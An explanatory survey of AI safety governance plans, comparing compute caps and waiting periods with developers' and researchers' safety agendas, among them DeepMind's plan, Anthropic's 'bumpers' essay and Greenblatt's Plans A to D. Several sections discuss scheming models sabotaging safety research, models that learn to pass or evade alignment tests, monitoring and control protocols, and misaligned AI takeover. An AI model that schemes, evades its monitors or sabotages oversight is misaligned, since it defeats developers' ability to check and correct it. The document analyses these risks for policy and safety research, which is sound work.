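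Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, however much it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, likewise think it much better to count harmless work as capabilities than to let capabilities work escape the limit, and they don't mind misclassifying work that uses little compute. They note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities, but they prefer a narrower definition, partly because it leaves companies some compute for improving safety. Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if auditors found the narrower definition too hard to apply.

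Under the strict rule, much of the work OpenAI promised compute for in 2023 would probably count as capabilities research. An AI system that can do alignment research as well as a person could very likely do other AI research too. A better way to train models on tasks that people can't evaluate would also make the models more useful. Work on detecting misaligned models would more plausibly be exempt.

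Under the strict rule, safety research that also improves capability would have to compete with pure capability research for the same 20 percent, and a company under commercial pressure would tend to choose the projects that improved its products most. A looser rule would let the company avoid the cap by labeling its capability research as safety. The strict rule is therefore better for a limit meant to slow progress, but it makes the cap a poor way to support alignment work that also improves capability.

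The August proposal tried to avoid sorting research by purpose. It would require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and at least 25 percent on "transparent" safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities. A company would have to publish the code and results of the transparent research, with limited exceptions. It could still use that compute for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging what the work was for.

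Publication would also make the safety research worse in some cases. Companies wouldn't want to use their production code in experiments if they had to reveal it, so researchers might study less relevant systems. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent, which would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it to 25 percent if the results were good.

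### Compute caps and waiting periods

Amodei would rather block the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The waiting period he wants would stop a company from using a much more capable new model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026) supports the waiting period in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but thinks it too short. His group's forecasting model gives these median delays:

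| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, delaying one pre-training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if research continues meanwhile. All of these delays are much shorter than the year that the 15 percent cap is supposed to gain. The numbers are very uncertain, though, and come from the people who designed the cap.

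A waiting period may still require a record of how a company uses its compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that an auditor must know what all of a company's chips are doing to confirm that the company is keeping a new model out of its research. Otherwise, the company could run the model on chips that nobody was watching. He makes the same argument about required safeguards, which a company could switch off on hidden hardware. If he is right, Anthropic's plan needs a record of compute use, though not a limit on compute. His group's August proposal is a little less demanding. It suggests that interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify a company's compute shares if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties.

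A cap also slows research, which reduces overhang. But a cap set at a constant share of compute gains most of its time early, while AI is still fairly weak, and the AI Futures Project admits that this is the opposite of what it wants. Extra time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and more capable models can help with alignment. Partly for this reason, Lifland and Dean, writing as elifland and romeo (2026) in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as only about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. If politics were no obstacle, they would use both, the cap to slow progress immediately and the waiting period for its later effect.

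## Where compute appears in developers' technical safety agendas

The leading developers' technical safety plans include nothing like the cap on research compute that Dean and Larsen propose. The most detailed of these plans is Google DeepMind's, from 2025. In it, Shah and colleagues factor compute into their forecasts of AI progress, their argument that progress will be fairly smooth, and their assessment of what is practical to monitor, but they never propose restricting it.

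### What Google DeepMind's plan covers

The plan is about severe harm, meaning harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. It prepares for AI that matches or beats 99 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues sort the dangers by their cause, because different causes need different defences:

- **Misuse:** a person tells the AI to do harm, for example to attack critical infrastructure.
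- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving a wrong answer that it knows will convince the people checking it.
- **Mistakes:** the AI does harm without knowing it, for example by overloading a transmission line that it didn't know needed maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it. One example is humanity gradually losing control of politics and the economy.

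The plan addresses only the first two. It leaves out mistakes on the grounds that ordinary testing and safety engineering will prevent most severe ones. It leaves out structural risks on the grounds that each needs its own solution, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't create. It also treats races between developers as a governance problem outside its scope. Many proposals to limit compute are meant to stop such races, so the plan's scope excludes much of the case for them.

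The plan makes five assumptions. AI will keep developing through more compute, more data and better algorithms. It will not stop improving at the human level. Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, but it could plausibly happen by 2030. AI that does AI research could make progress accelerate. Finally, AI's abilities will grow without large jumps as long as the inputs grow gradually. Because time may be short, Shah and colleagues favour "anytime" measures, which a developer could quickly add to its existing methods.

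To prevent misuse, DeepMind tests whether a model has dangerous abilities. If it does, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors users, restricts access and protects the weights. Testers then try to break these safeguards. They get advantages an outsider would lack, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might put in more effort.

The first line of defence against misalignment is to train the model well, which becomes difficult once people can't judge its work. Shah and colleagues put most weight on debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers and a human judges the arguments. A lawyer would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but could quickly judge whether a few lines flagged by one copy of the model were a mistake. Debate works only if a model can refute a lie more easily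 than it can get away with one.

The experiments they cite had mixed results. Debate helped judges who could not see all of a text that the debaters had read. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not clearly beat asking the judge directly. In one experiment, training models to debate improved judges' accuracy by about 4 percent. A test in which judges who couldn't program decided questions about code mostly failed. AI control, the second line of defence, therefore matters a good deal. It treats the model as an employee who might be disloyal.

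### Compute as a forecast

Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, while better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given result every eight months. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 11 each year. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP looks feasible by 2030, which is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 2,000 times the threshold in California's law.

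They conclude that none of four possible obstacles is likely to prevent such a run: too little electricity, too few chips, too little data, and the minimum time that a network needs to process each batch. A treaty advocate would see chips and electricity as things governments can restrict, while DeepMind's plan treats their future supply as something a safety team has to prepare for.

The plan comes closer to the effect of a cap when it asks whether AI could speed up its own development without any new chips. Shah and colleagues use a model from economics in which A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the amount of research effort:

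growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and θ is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute, c, then the effort is c × A, because better software gets more research out of the same chips. Substituting this gives:

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

If the ratio λ ÷ β is above 1, each software improvement makes the next one come faster, and progress can accelerate without more chips. If it is below 1, progress slows. The best data come from computer chess, where the estimated ratio is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is still possible. In the other fields studied, the median estimates are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. If λ is 1, the growth rate falls by about 13 percent with each doubling of efficiency when the ratio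 is 0.83, and rises by about 15 percent when it is 1.25.

The equation also implies that a cap on compute would delay a takeoff but not prevent it, which Shah and colleagues don't discuss. With λ equal to 1, halving the compute halves the growth rate at every level of efficiency, so AI takes twice as long to reach any given level, but this doesn't change whether growth accelerates. However, the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and its users admit that this makes growth look too fast. If experiments are a serious bottleneck, a cap would have a larger effect than the equation implies.

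Shah and colleagues conclude instead that safety research must also use AI to keep up. If AI turned out to help capability research much more than safety research, they would invest more in applying AI to safety. They don't discuss slowing capability research.

### Smooth progress, if the inputs are smooth

The plan depends most on the assumption that AI abilities will grow smoothly with compute, data and research effort, without sudden jumps. If they do, developers can test their safeguards on each model and fix what fails before the next one. They need to prepare only for the next few steps in scale, and can leave superintelligence for later.

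Shah and colleagues cite decent evidence that AI abilities improve gradually as compute increases. One study predicted average performance on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the compute. Another extrapolated scores on broad tests over a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 points. That margin is wide for a safety team, because a model expected to score 50 percent might score 70. Abilities on single tasks jump more often, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct. The two cases they describe both involved increases in training compute of roughly tenfold or more.

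As those two cases show, the assumption of smooth progress applies only "given relatively gradual increases in the inputs", and nothing in the plan keeps the increases gradual. Shah and colleagues observe that tenfold steps are "rare though not unheard of". If compute grows fourfold a year, a developer that trained no intermediate models for 20 months and then used all its compute would take such a step. If the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 came partly from catching up after two years of failed scaling, OpenAI has recently made the kind of jump that the assumption doesn't cover.

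The acceleration doesn't refute the assumption of continuity, which concerns progress relative to inputs rather than calendar time. If AI researchers do ten years of work in one, abilities may increase sharply that year and progress would still count as continuous. Shah and colleagues accept this, and expect AI to help with safety planning so that people aren't overwhelmed. A limit on how much a developer may scale up between one tested model and the next would support the assumption more directly. The company could adopt such a limit without a treaty, but the plan doesn't suggest one.

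### Compute as a cost of oversight

The plan also treats compute as a constraint on monitoring. Thorough checks of a powerful model's work take too much compute to run on everything it does, so lighter checks have to come first and refer doubtful cases for thorough checking. Suppose that a light check takes 1 percent as much compute as the answer it examines, a thorough check takes ten times as much as the answer, and one answer in 200 needs the thorough check. Monitoring then adds 6 percent to the compute needed to run the model, whereas thorough checks on every answer would add 1,000 percent.

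A company short of chips will be tempted to send fewer answers for the thorough check, so compute does constrain safety here. This constraint applies to the overseers and doesn't limit the size of the model they oversee.

Shah and colleagues' proposal for "limited optimisation" comes closest to a restriction on compute. An AI agent could choose at random from, say, the best 10 percent of the actions it has considered instead of always taking the best one. The idea is that cheating on a task takes more search than doing it properly, so an agent that searches less is less likely to cheat. They expect this simple version to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. They are more hopeful about training agents over shorter time horizons, with an overseer approving each plan. Both methods change how a model pursues its goals without changing the size of the training run.

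### Compute as a reason to run tests

Compute can trigger an action in developers' safety frameworks, but these frameworks depend mainly on capability thresholds, which are hard to test. For example, the threshold "can help an amateur build a bioweapon" has no obvious pass mark, and nobody can ethically run the full experiment, so testers use substitutes such as written questions about making a pathogen. Developers also can't test continuously, so a model might cross a threshold between tests. They therefore leave a safety buffer by choosing a test result that should appear before the model reaches the real threshold. They measure this buffer in effective compute, as Anthropic did in its 2024 policy, or in months.

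Suppose a developer repeats its tests whenever effective compute has grown fivefold. At the growth rates above, that happens about every eight months. If the developer counted only raw FLOP, it would wait 14 months between tests.

A compute cap set at the same fivefold increase would stop the developer even if the model were harmless, whereas the testing trigger lets it continue if the results are good enough. A schedule in months could replace the trigger without much damage to the framework, though months become a worse measure when progress speeds up. According to METR's figures, OpenAI's pretraining loss improved as much in six months of 2026 as it had in three and a half years before.

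Effective compute also misses improvements that need hardly any training. Shah and colleagues mention a cybersecurity test on which researchers raised a model's performance up to 20-fold by letting it use tools and reason step by step, among other techniques. A developer that waited for its effective compute to grow fivefold before testing again could miss a change of that size.

### When alignment keeps failing

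*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay from Anthropic, argues that developers should become very good at noticing alignment failures. Its author, who says the opinions are his own, doubts that researchers will understand alignment well before AI reaches the level of human experts. Under his plan, developers would train a model with today's methods and examine it in many ways, including looking at its internal workings. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would continue monitoring the model after release.

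The approach depends on having enough separate tests. Each time a developer retrains a model until the warnings stop, it risks selecting one that has merely learned to avoid them. The author thinks that a full set of excellent tests might survive thousands of rounds, while two or three could fail within a handful. A simple calculation supports him, up to a point. The table assumes the worst case, in which every retrained model is still misaligned, and gives the chance that at least one of them passes every test:

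| Tests | Chance that each test misses the problem | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 9% | 61% | almost 100% |
| 6 | 30% | 0.07% | 0.7% | 52% |
| 6 | 10% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Thousands of rounds are safe only if each test is very good and the tests fail independently. A model that can tell when it is being tested might get past several tests at once, which would make the actual risk much higher.

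If the attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer should "change plans" and explain as well as it can why alignment seems intractable. The essay doesn't specify the new plan. It proposes sharing the lessons with other developers and with governments, which could then respond to the danger, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping.

Compute comes up only as a possible expense. The most promising way to align a model might need huge amounts of it, or each new attempt might mean throwing away much of a costly training run. In that case, the author writes, the plan still needs competitors and regulators to allow developers "however much time is needed". This is a large condition, and he acknowledges that developers can't count on having that time because of competition and the lack of regulation. Anthropic's later proposals for pacing are an attempt to secure that time.

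The essay states that developers had "not yet failed badly at alignment". The later attack on Hugging Face makes that claim harder to defend. The essay also predicts that the method will become unreliable once models reason much better than people, and by 2026 models were already producing groundbreaking mathematics.

OpenAI has given compute a bigger positive role. Shah and colleagues describe its approach as focused on automating alignment research, which they themselves regard as a way to speed up the work rather than the main goal. Automated research runs on chips, so a general limit on compute could also slow OpenAI's safety work.

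OpenAI is also more definite than the other two about when to stop. But its rule for models that reach Critical capability, and its November 2026 commitment to keep people in control of superintelligence, depend on what a model can do and whether people can control it, not on its training compute. OpenAI itself would decide when a model had reached the Critical level.

DeepMind's plan has no equivalent instruction. If training fails to produce an aligned model, the second line of defence is meant to contain the model. Shah and colleagues consider shutting down a system that is clearly misbehaving, but they think its overseers will rarely be sure enough to justify a shutdown, and that a closer investigation will usually come first.

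They want a developer to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The simplest kind argues that the model is too weak to do serious harm, but they warn that this may soon stop being true. A cap on training compute would keep it true for longer, at least until better algorithms made up for the limited compute. The other arguments need reliable monitoring, better evidence about what training rewards, or a much deeper understanding of how models work. The plan therefore moves on to arguments that depend on unfinished research, without discussing a cap that could extend the first one.

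### Is the silence a fair division of labour?

The plan can be defended on the grounds that a technical paper should cover technical methods. Shah and colleagues write that "a full approach would also discuss governance, which is equally if not more important". They point out that if one developer protects its models and another doesn't, a criminal can use the unprotected ones. They also call the plan a roadmap with many unsolved problems. They are therefore open about the plan being incomplete, and it would be odd to blame safety researchers for not drafting international agreements as well.

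This defence works well for laws and treaties, but less well for decisions that DeepMind can make alone, such as how much larger to make the next model and how long to study the current one first. These are engineering decisions that clearly affect safety, and the assumption of smooth progress depends on them. Leaving them out makes the plan look more self-sufficient than it is, because it relies on gradual scaling but does not require anyone at the company to scale gradually.

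The plan is also not quite neutral about restraint. In the introduction, Shah and colleagues warn that premature regulation can backfire, and they cite airline deregulation as an example of large economic benefits without a loss of safety. After describing the benefits of AGI, they write that "decisions taken to forego such benefits require significant evidence and careful consideration". They accept that severe harms call for precaution, so they aren't arguing against all limits. But the paper already goes beyond purely technical questions when it discusses the benefits lost by holding back, and it could have spent a page on what holding back might gain. The governance measures they ask for are shared standards and best practices, which would make developers more careful without necessarily slowing any of them down.

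## Researchers' plans for the early arrival of powerful AI

Google DeepMind's researchers favoured safeguards that a developer could add quickly, because they thought very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. Other researchers have planned for even less time. They consider what a company could do in two or three years, with competitors close behind and little help from governments, and they rarely propose a limit on compute. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, has written a separate plan for each level of political will, meaning how much governments and companies would give up for safety. Compute's role in his plans changes as political will declines.

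### Short timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, described a typical short timeline in *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025). He expected AI to do eight-hour engineering tasks reliably in 2026 and to replace a top researcher at a leading laboratory in 2027. By 2028 companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers, and by 2030 billions of superhuman AI systems would be working throughout society. These were his median dates, but he argued that people who thought this timeline had just over a 10 percent chance of being right should still want a plan.

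Hobbhahn accepted that a shortage of hardware might slow AI's self-improvement, but he found it plausible that AI could improve itself through software alone. If he is right, a cap on chips would delay self-improvement but not prevent it, as DeepMind's growth equation also implies.

He took his dates largely from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project. Earlier in 2026 the project wrote that coding agents had improved faster than it expected. In July it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2030 by default, or in 2040 if the American and Chinese governments act decisively. It has since shortened its forecasts again, and every contributor to its latest update thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

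A date that Hobbhahn had to defend as plausible is now a leading forecasting group's main expectation, and a company that adopted his plan today might have about a year to carry it out. Some informed people still reject the whole scenario. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found *AI 2040* so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. Lee mainly disputes how much a superintelligence could do, so evidence that AI is improving quickly won't settle the disagreement.

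### What Hobbhahn proposed

Hobbhahn imagined a laboratory telling him that it would build AGI by 2027 and would follow his plan if he asked for a delay of no more than three months. He assumed that alignment research would produce no breakthroughs, only better versions of existing tools. He also assumed no major treaty and no large new laws in the United States or Britain, though governments might make some voluntary commitments compulsory and require outside audits.

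Under those conditions he thought a developer had to achieve at least two things:

- By the time an AI can replace a top researcher, its weights and the company's algorithmic secrets must have protection at RAND's SL4 or better.
- The first AI that greatly speeds up research, perhaps tenfold, must not be successfully scheming, which means secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate.

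The second goal matters because this AI would do most of the safety research for its successors. Hobbhahn hoped it could do 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than a year. If it were scheming, it could sabotage that research. If the first goal were not met, a thief could run the same model and ignore the research.

Hobbhahn sorted his measures into two layers, and most of the first depends on whether people can read a model's reasoning. He wanted developers to keep the written chain of thought readable and accurate, even if this doubled the cost of ordinary uses and made high-stakes ones five times as expensive. If they succeed, their main defence is to monitor the reasoning and the resulting actions, with AI control as a backup. If they fail, control becomes the main defence and monitoring the backup.

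Some of this monitoring takes little computing power. A small, fast model can monitor a large one, and a simple probe of the large model's internal activity adds almost no computation. Hobbhahn thought nobody had tried very hard to make such methods work in practice. The first layer also includes strong security, better tests and research into how scheming develops. For example, he suggested searching 100 million real responses for signs of scheming.

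The second layer includes improving current alignment training, doing more basic research, being open about safety plans, and building the kind of safety culture he thought only militaries might have. He doubted that companies could build such a culture in time. If they could manage only one part of it, he wanted their leaders to agree on what evidence would make them pause development, and then to look for that evidence.

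Compute is nearly absent from Hobbhahn's plan. He wanted security measures to stop employees from running large, unmonitored fine-tuning jobs, which would restrict access to a company's chips but not the number it uses. He assumed nobody would be willing to stop racing, which rules out a cap on compute. He also pointed out an inconsistency in his own plan, since a company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay extra for readable reasoning.

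### The missing governments

A commenter called Akash liked the post but objected that it left nearly everything to the laboratories. He sketched an alternative plan for the same short period, with governments doing most of the work. Researchers would demonstrate dangerous abilities to officials, train people to explain misalignment to senior policymakers, and prepare detailed proposals for an international project. They would also develop ways to verify a treaty and decide what the other laboratories should do if one pulled far ahead.

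Akash thought it was a mistake to assume that the US government would not get involved. ChatGPT had already increased the government's interest in AI more than many people expected, and the September 11 attacks had quickly led to the Patriot Act. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see someone write the government-led plan in more detail.

Other readers asked what would happen outside the careful company. DeepSeek had released a model roughly as good as OpenAI's o1 about nine weeks after o1 came out, probably without stealing any weights. One commenter concluded that the leading company would have about nine weeks to make sure nobody else built an unsafe AI, and asked how safety research would help with that. Monitoring and security inside one company don't restrain other companies. A limit on compute is one of the few measures that could restrain them, if it covered them too.

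Hobbhahn did concede that he had overstated another claim, that any plan without the whole first layer would very likely end in catastrophe. A reader had replied that readable reasoning and monitoring alone would probably stop the first research AI from scheming successfully. Hobbhahn said he had meant that the risk would be higher than humanity should accept.

His scenario also depends on governments more than its assumptions suggest, though to guard the AI rather than to slow it down. The US government and military protect the leading project, and he lists "sufficiently good international AI governance" among the further conditions he would want met.

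Events have partly supported both Hobbhahn and Akash. There is still no major treaty, and the state laws and planned audits of 2026 are close to what Hobbhahn assumed. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, the kind of sudden intervention that Akash had told planners not to rule out.

### Karnofsky's playbook and Bowman's checklist

Hobbhahn knew of earlier efforts, including Sam Bowman's checklist and a 2022 list by Holden Karnofsky, but thought them insufficient for what was at stake. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expanded his ideas in 2023 into what he called a playbook. He thought that a plan suits a problem people will certainly fail at unless they hit several targets. He saw a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover even with little further effort, so he preferred a set of measures that each improve the odds:

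- alignment research
- standards and monitoring
- a successful but careful AI company
- information security

Even partial success at any of these would help, and great success at one of the first three could be enough if the others went badly. For example, a careful company with a lead of several months could use early human-level AI to do a lot of alignment research. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was the president of Anthropic, which is relevant because many of his readers thought helping any AI company did more harm than good.

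The playbook comes closest to restricting compute in its proposals for standards. In Karnofsky's example, once an AI seems able to copy itself and survive on its own, the developer may not release it or significantly scale up without strong evidence of security and alignment. A capability triggers this standard, but the result could be a halt to larger training runs. Such standards would at first be voluntary and fairly easy to evade. Governments might later adopt them, and the United States might impose them on other countries without a treaty, through sanctions or even cyberattacks. Karnofsky therefore left much more room for state power than Hobbhahn did. That power could have included control of chips, but he didn't make chips the means of enforcement.

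Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote *The Checklist* (2024) about what Anthropic or a similar developer would have to achieve for the arrival of broadly superhuman AI to go well. Its three chapters follow the abilities of the developer's best models rather than dates. In the first, the company prepares. In the second, AI takes on much of the safety research, which Bowman called "making the AI systems do our homework". The third covers life after AI has transformed the world.

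One of the first tasks on Bowman's checklist is to stay close to the frontier of capability. A company needs a growing supply of chips to do that, so his approach would be hard to combine with a strict cap on compute unless the cap also applied to competitors. Security is the more obvious weakness. One reader objected that the checklist seemed to postpone protection against the most capable states until AI was broadly superhuman, even though a company would need it as soon as AI made research more than five times as fast.

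### Four levels of political will

Greenblatt published his plans in October 2025. Plan A is for a world with enough political will for a strong international agreement, which could spread the most dangerous period of AI progress over about ten years. In Plan B, the US government treats a lead for American companies as a top security priority, and the companies get one to three years to work on misalignment. In Plan C, governments do little, but the leading company is willing to use its months-long lead to work on safety. In Plan D, the leading company is unwilling to do that, so safety depends on ten to thirty concerned employees, who can get perhaps 3 percent of its compute.

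*AI 2040* uses the same letters and explains Plan A at length. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, say the plan aims to replace a race with roughly a decade of slower, more open development. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that a delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it raises.

Compute is essential to the first steps of Plan A. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world then stops training new models, probably under a system for verifying that chips only run existing models. In Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China jointly control new chips and trace 98.5 percent of the old ones. For every 10 million H100s, the untraced 1.5 percent is 150,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^26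 FLOP in about 16 days if someone managed to gather them in one place.

Training resumes once negotiators have agreed on rules. Frontier companies must then publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but not release the weights. Each side also puts new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, so China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each would destroy its own chips to stop the other from taking them, which the scenario calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

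Compute plays different roles in the plans that assume less political will. In the *AI 2040* version of Plan B, the United States sabotages foreign projects to gain time, which denies rivals computing power much more forcefully than export controls do. In Plan C, the leading company limits only its own development. In Plan D, nobody limits development, and compute matters to the safety staff mainly as a budget for their work. The restrictions disappear as political will declines, because each requires someone with authority over the chips' owners, but safety research needs chips under every plan.

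The people who wrote Plan A don't expect it to happen. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors give it a 3 to 15 percent chance, and estimate a 48 percent chance that such an agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. These figures imply a chance of about 2 to 8 percent that the world adopts Plan A and keeps it working for a decade. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

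Greenblatt agrees that Plan A is unlikely, but thinks it is worth pushing for because even a partial or badly executed version would help. Hobbhahn's first reaction, which Mowshowitz also quotes, was that too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that the problem is very hard and that this is the best plan available. He endorses it even though his own plan had assumed there would be no major treaty.

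### When to stop and hand over to AI

Greenblatt and Larsen worked out a version of Plan C in an alignment roadmap published with *AI 2040*. They describe it as a very rough draft. They assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its nearest competitor and is willing to slow down for several months.

The company prepares until AI makes its research labour about three times as productive. It then uses AI for safety work, with safeguards in case the AI is scheming, and continues to build stronger models. It stops building stronger models once they could, if aligned, take over both AI research and the continuing safety work. The company uses most of its lead to make those models trustworthy. It then hands over to AI systems, which do nearly all the work of building their successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions.

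The argument for waiting so long is that a month of pausing is worth more when AI can do more of the research. In one estimate, Greenblatt assumes that safety research speeds up less than AI research as a whole:

safety speed-up = (AI research speed-up)^0.6

Suppose a company has a six-month lead and pauses for five of those months. If it pauses when AI research is 3 times as fast as it would be without AI, safety research is 1.9 times as fast, and the pause yields about 10 months of safety research at the pace without AI. If it waits until AI research is 15 times as fast, safety research is 5.1 times as fast, and the same pause yields about 25 months. Larsen estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI research will be 5 to 100 times as fast at the stopping point.

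Hobbhahn's hope of fitting 100 years of safety research into one year looks optimistic given these figures. To achieve it, AI research as a whole would have to go more than 2,000 times as fast, by Greenblatt's formula. Greenblatt also expects safety research to fall further behind at high speeds, partly because its results are hard for people to check.

Waiting makes sense only if the period before the stopping point is fairly safe. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some risk of losing control during that period in exchange for more time at the end. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that the period is safe enough, since the agents involved were apparently still well short of the stopping point.

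A company needs a large lead to pause earlier and still have enough time left at the threshold. If its lead is small, it must also save some time for the AI systems that take over, because they will have competitors too.

Security also affects the decision. Suppose American companies coordinate well but can't protect their secrets, and Chinese developers advance mainly by stealing them. Every American advance then speeds up China as well, so the companies lose almost nothing by slowing down early. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that the companies might then move only as fast as China would by itself. Weak security removes much of the reason to race towards the threshold, because a company needs strong security to build a lead that it can use there.

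They also consider a company that stops entirely, lets its competitors overtake it, and gives its safety research to whichever gets furthest. They think this might look obviously right in hindsight, but expect chief executives to refuse.

After the handover, the AI systems would still have to deal with other developers by outrunning them, giving them an alignment method that needs few enough resources that they would use it, or stopping them through regulation or sabotage. A plan that began without controls on other people's computing power could therefore end with AI systems choosing how to use such controls. Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the roadmap's most likely outcome, and they recommend the roadmap only for companies that can't get more time.

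### Political will and the role of compute

| Plan | Assumed time left | Who must act | Main protection | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's playbook, 2023 | Not specified | Researchers and companies, later governments | Several partial measures | Standards may halt scaling |
| Bowman's checklist, September 2024 | Stages based on ability, not dates | One leading developer | Safeguards, then safety research by AI | Needed to stay at the frontier |
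| Hobbhahn's plan, January 2025 | 2 to 3 years, with at most 3 months' delay | AI companies | Monitoring, control and security | Limits on employees' use only |
| Greenblatt's Plan A, October 2025 | About 10 years, if governments slow AI | United States, China and others | International agreement | Declared, monitored and, in *AI 2040*, destroyed if the deal fails |
| Greenblatt's Plan B, October 2025 | 1 to 3 years | US government | A protected American lead | Denied to rivals |
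| Greenblatt's Plan C, October 2025 | Some months | Leading company | Safety work during its lead | The company's own choice |
| Greenblatt's Plan D, October 2025 | Almost no extra time | 10 to 30 employees | Whatever safeguards they can add | About 3 percent for safety |
| Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, July 2026 | A lead of 1 to 12 months | Leading company | A pause, then handover to aligned AI | The company stops scaling up |

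Researchers who leave compute limits out of their plans mostly do so because they don't expect anyone to impose them. Hobbhahn said this explicitly, and Greenblatt supports strong controls on compute when he assumes that governments would enforce them. If a plan for one company doesn't include a cap, that is therefore poor evidence that its author thinks caps don't work.

Political will doesn't fully determine whether a plan restricts computing power. Plan A assumes governments are willing to do almost anything, yet it lets the world build many more data centres and tries to slow algorithms instead. Larsen thinks this is wise only if faster scaling has large benefits, inspectors can reliably verify what data centres are doing, and both sides would actually destroy their chips. In the comments on *AI 2040*, a contributor from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, preferred that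 governments heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. The contributor thought this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

Another commenter thought restricting data centres might not be enough, because researchers would probably publish a method for producing superhuman AI on modest hardware. This commenter wanted penalties for sharing such discoveries. Kokotajlo replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. All three would use a powerful government to slow AI down, but they disagree about whether chips or ideas will be scarcer.

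## Arguments for putting compute second

Researchers who leave compute limits out of their plans mostly do so because they doubt anyone would impose them. Developers and other critics have further reasons. Some are about compute itself and would apply even if governments were eager to act. Others are about what is realistic or who is writing the plan. These reasons also support different conclusions, since a good argument against an international cap may not apply to a reporting threshold.

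### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

A rule based on training compute makes sense only if the FLOP used to train a model roughly indicates how dangerous the model is. But better methods keep reducing the FLOP needed for a given ability, and a finished model can often do more if its user lets it compute for longer. The level of danger that corresponds to a fixed number of FLOP therefore changes every year, and critics conclude that safety plans shouldn't depend on such a number.

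The AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), argues that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is poorly understood and keeps changing. Altman made a milder version of this argument to the Senate in 2023, and OpenAI would now rather limit a model's loss than its compute.

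How serious the problem is depends on how fast methods improve, and estimates of that rate vary enormously. The standard estimate, which Ho and colleagues published in 2024, is that the compute needed for a given result fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year", according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds a rate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. That figure includes post-training, and it measures how little compute later developers needed to match a level already reached. Gundlach's estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is only about 1.6-fold a year, with the data and model size held fixed.

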